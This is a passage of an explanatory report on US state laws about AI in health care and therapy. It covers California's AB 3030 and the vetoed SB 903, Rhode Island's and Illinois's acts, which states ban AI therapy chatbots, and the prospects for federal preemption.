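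AB 3030 defines its scope by subject matter, which reflects the contents of a message better than a list of tasks does. The law requires a notice because AI tends to invent facts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) contrasts a chatbot that misspells "Berenstain Bears" with settings where an invented fact could be deadly. This supports a notice on health messages, but invented facts can also do harm in administrative messages. A wrong date for a scan can delay a diagnosis, and AB 3030 would treat that error as clerical.

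Exempting messages that a professional has checked is appealing. When a nurse has read and approved a reply, the patient is getting the nurse's answer, and an AI label might make the patient distrust good advice. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to review messages, since they can then omit the label. In *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), a joint letter, the California Hospital Association and the state medical association accept that patients want to know who really wrote their messages, and say they are neutral on the bill after amendments.

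AB 3030 doesn't define "read and reviewed", so a five-second glance might qualify. Experiments on drafted replies show that reviewers miss a lot even when they try. Patients can't tell whether a review was careful, because the notice is left out either way. California's law on insurers is stricter, since it requires the professional to consider the patient's own history.

SB 903 came closest to dealing with the suicidal client. It defined "triage or screening" as assessing someone's symptoms to determine how urgently they need therapy. An early version barred AI from doing this. The bill as amended in July allowed AI to do it, and to detect mental states, with a licensed professional's review and approval, so software could have flagged such a client. But a booking program that gives every client the next free slot doesn't assess anyone, so it would still have counted as scheduling.

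The same bill did not require a review of therapy notes. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) had suggested considering a review requirement for every supplementary task, but the legislature added one only for data analysis. The board, which licenses therapists, also wanted written consent, because a spoken agreement is hard to prove. It had already received a complaint about a therapist who used AI to write notes after the client had refused. It expected the bill to lead to about 150 more complaints a year, an increase of 5%.

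### Other states and the federal government

California's legislature passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that Newsom signed AB 1979, a separate bill on AI in health care. California also bars AI products from implying that they are licensed clinicians.

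Rhode Island copied much of the Illinois act in June 2026, with important changes. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) corrects the definition of administrative support so that the term excludes only therapeutic communication. It drops the ban on detecting emotions, which removes the difficulty over alerting a therapist. It also lets AI communicate therapeutically with a client who has an established relationship with a therapist and has consented. Unlike in Illinois, the therapist is not responsible for the software's "outputs".

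Read literally, the consent rule in Rhode Island's act covers only AI companions and AI designed to simulate emotional attachment, so it may not apply to an ordinary AI scribe. A second Rhode Island law partly fills this gap by requiring providers to tell patients when AI documents a visit and to review the record for accuracy (Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins, 2026, *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*). Under AB 3030, a review replaces the notice. Rhode Island requires both, which is the better rule if busy clinicians may not read the records carefully.

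Counts of states that ban AI therapy vary because the laws differ. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a review published by an app maker, describes Tennessee's law as a single sentence about advertising. Moen finds that Vermont, like Illinois, requires a licensed professional to provide any therapy offered through AI. Nevada prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as therapists, while Utah permits and regulates mental health chatbots.

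President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating it anyway. In late September 2026, AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that relies on industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

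Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not a presidential warning. The rules for therapists and clinics are also harder to challenge than most AI laws, because states have long licensed both. The Illinois act's ban on offering AI therapy to the public is probably its most vulnerable part, since it affects software companies across the country. As of late October 2026, Moen had found no federal statute on AI therapy that could replace it.
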